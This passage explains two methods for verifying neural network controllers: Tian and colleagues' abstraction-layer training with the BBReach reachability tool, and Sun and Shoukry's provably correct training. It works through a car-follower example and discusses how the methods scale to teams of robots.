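Another approach changes the network itself, so that checking one point in each cell is enough. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, add an abstraction layer in front of the first hidden layer. It replaces each input x with the lower and upper ends of the interval that contains it. For intervals of width δ starting at L, these are

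lower = L + δ⌊(x − L)/δ⌋, upper = lower + δ.

The rest of the network receives only these two numbers. With one-metre cells, gaps of 4.1 m and 4.9 m both become the pair 4 and 5, so the network outputs the same action for both. Running the network once therefore gives its exact action for the whole cell, as with rounded inputs. A network with this layer could not produce the spike at 4.3 m that the check of cell centres missed.

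The layer's settings stay fixed during training, so the network learns from the same coarse inputs it will receive in use. This is an advantage over rounding the inputs only after training, since the network may then act on inputs that differ from those it learned from.

A program called BBReach uses these networks to compute which states a system can reach. At each time step, it does the following:

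1. Cut the current set of states along the cell boundaries.
2. Run the network once for each piece.
3. Bound the motion under that fixed action, including the time between ticks.
4. Merge neighbouring results into larger boxes, which may add some unreachable states but keeps the number of boxes manageable.

Tian and colleagues prove that the result contains every reachable state. They tested 28 networks on seven control tasks with two to six state variables. The networks earned about as much reward as ordinary ones, and training took at most eight seconds longer. On one task, BBReach proved that the system reaches its goal and avoids the unsafe region, while the bounds from two other tools, Polar and Verisig 2.0, became too wide before the system reached the goal. The other tools had to analyse separately trained networks without the layer, so the comparison measures the combined effect of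 the new networks and the new program.

All seven tasks have a single controller. In a team, each network query would take much less computation with the layer, but the number of cells and joint states would stay the same. The model must still allow for sensor errors near cell boundaries.

### Training only controllers that have passed the check

A network that is constant on each cell loses some precision because it cannot respond to small differences in position. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, keep the response continuous within each cell but restrict the linear pieces of the ReLU network that produces it. In the follower example, each piece has the form u = kd + b, so k and b fully describe it.

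The method divides the possible values of k and b into families, just as it divides the states into cells. For every cell and family, a program computes where the system could go under any controller in that family. For example, when the gap d is between 5 and 10 m, k is between 0.4 and 0.6, and b is between −1.2 and −0.8, the follower drives at most 0.6d − 0.8. The next gap is then at least 0.4d + 0.8, which is never below 2.8 m. Every network whose pieces in this cell belong to this family is therefore safe there for the next step.

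A backward search then removes each cell in which every family may lead to an obstacle or an already removed cell. This is the same calculation as for a shield, with families of controllers in place of actions. For each remaining cell, the method chooses a safe family and trains a small network. Whenever training moves a piece of the network out of the family, a linear program adjusts the last layer's weights to bring it back while keeping the change in output small. Additional layers with fixed weights combine the small networks into one.

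The finished controller needs no shield while it runs, and Sun and Shoukry prove that it satisfies the safety requirement from every remaining cell. They cannot give the same guarantee that it reaches its goal. The finite model helps identify promising families, but the trained network needs a separate check and perhaps more training. Because the networks are local, retraining a few of them may be enough.

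They demonstrated the method in simulation and on a real robotic vehicle, but not on a team of robots, where the number of families would be a serious obstacle. A robot with four state variables and two motor commands has ten numbers in each linear piece, and dividing each number's range in two gives 1,024 families per cell. A single controller for five such robots would have 210 numbers in each piece and about 10⁶³ families per cell. The method would therefore have to treat each robot separately and make assumptions about the others, as the shields for the line of cars do.
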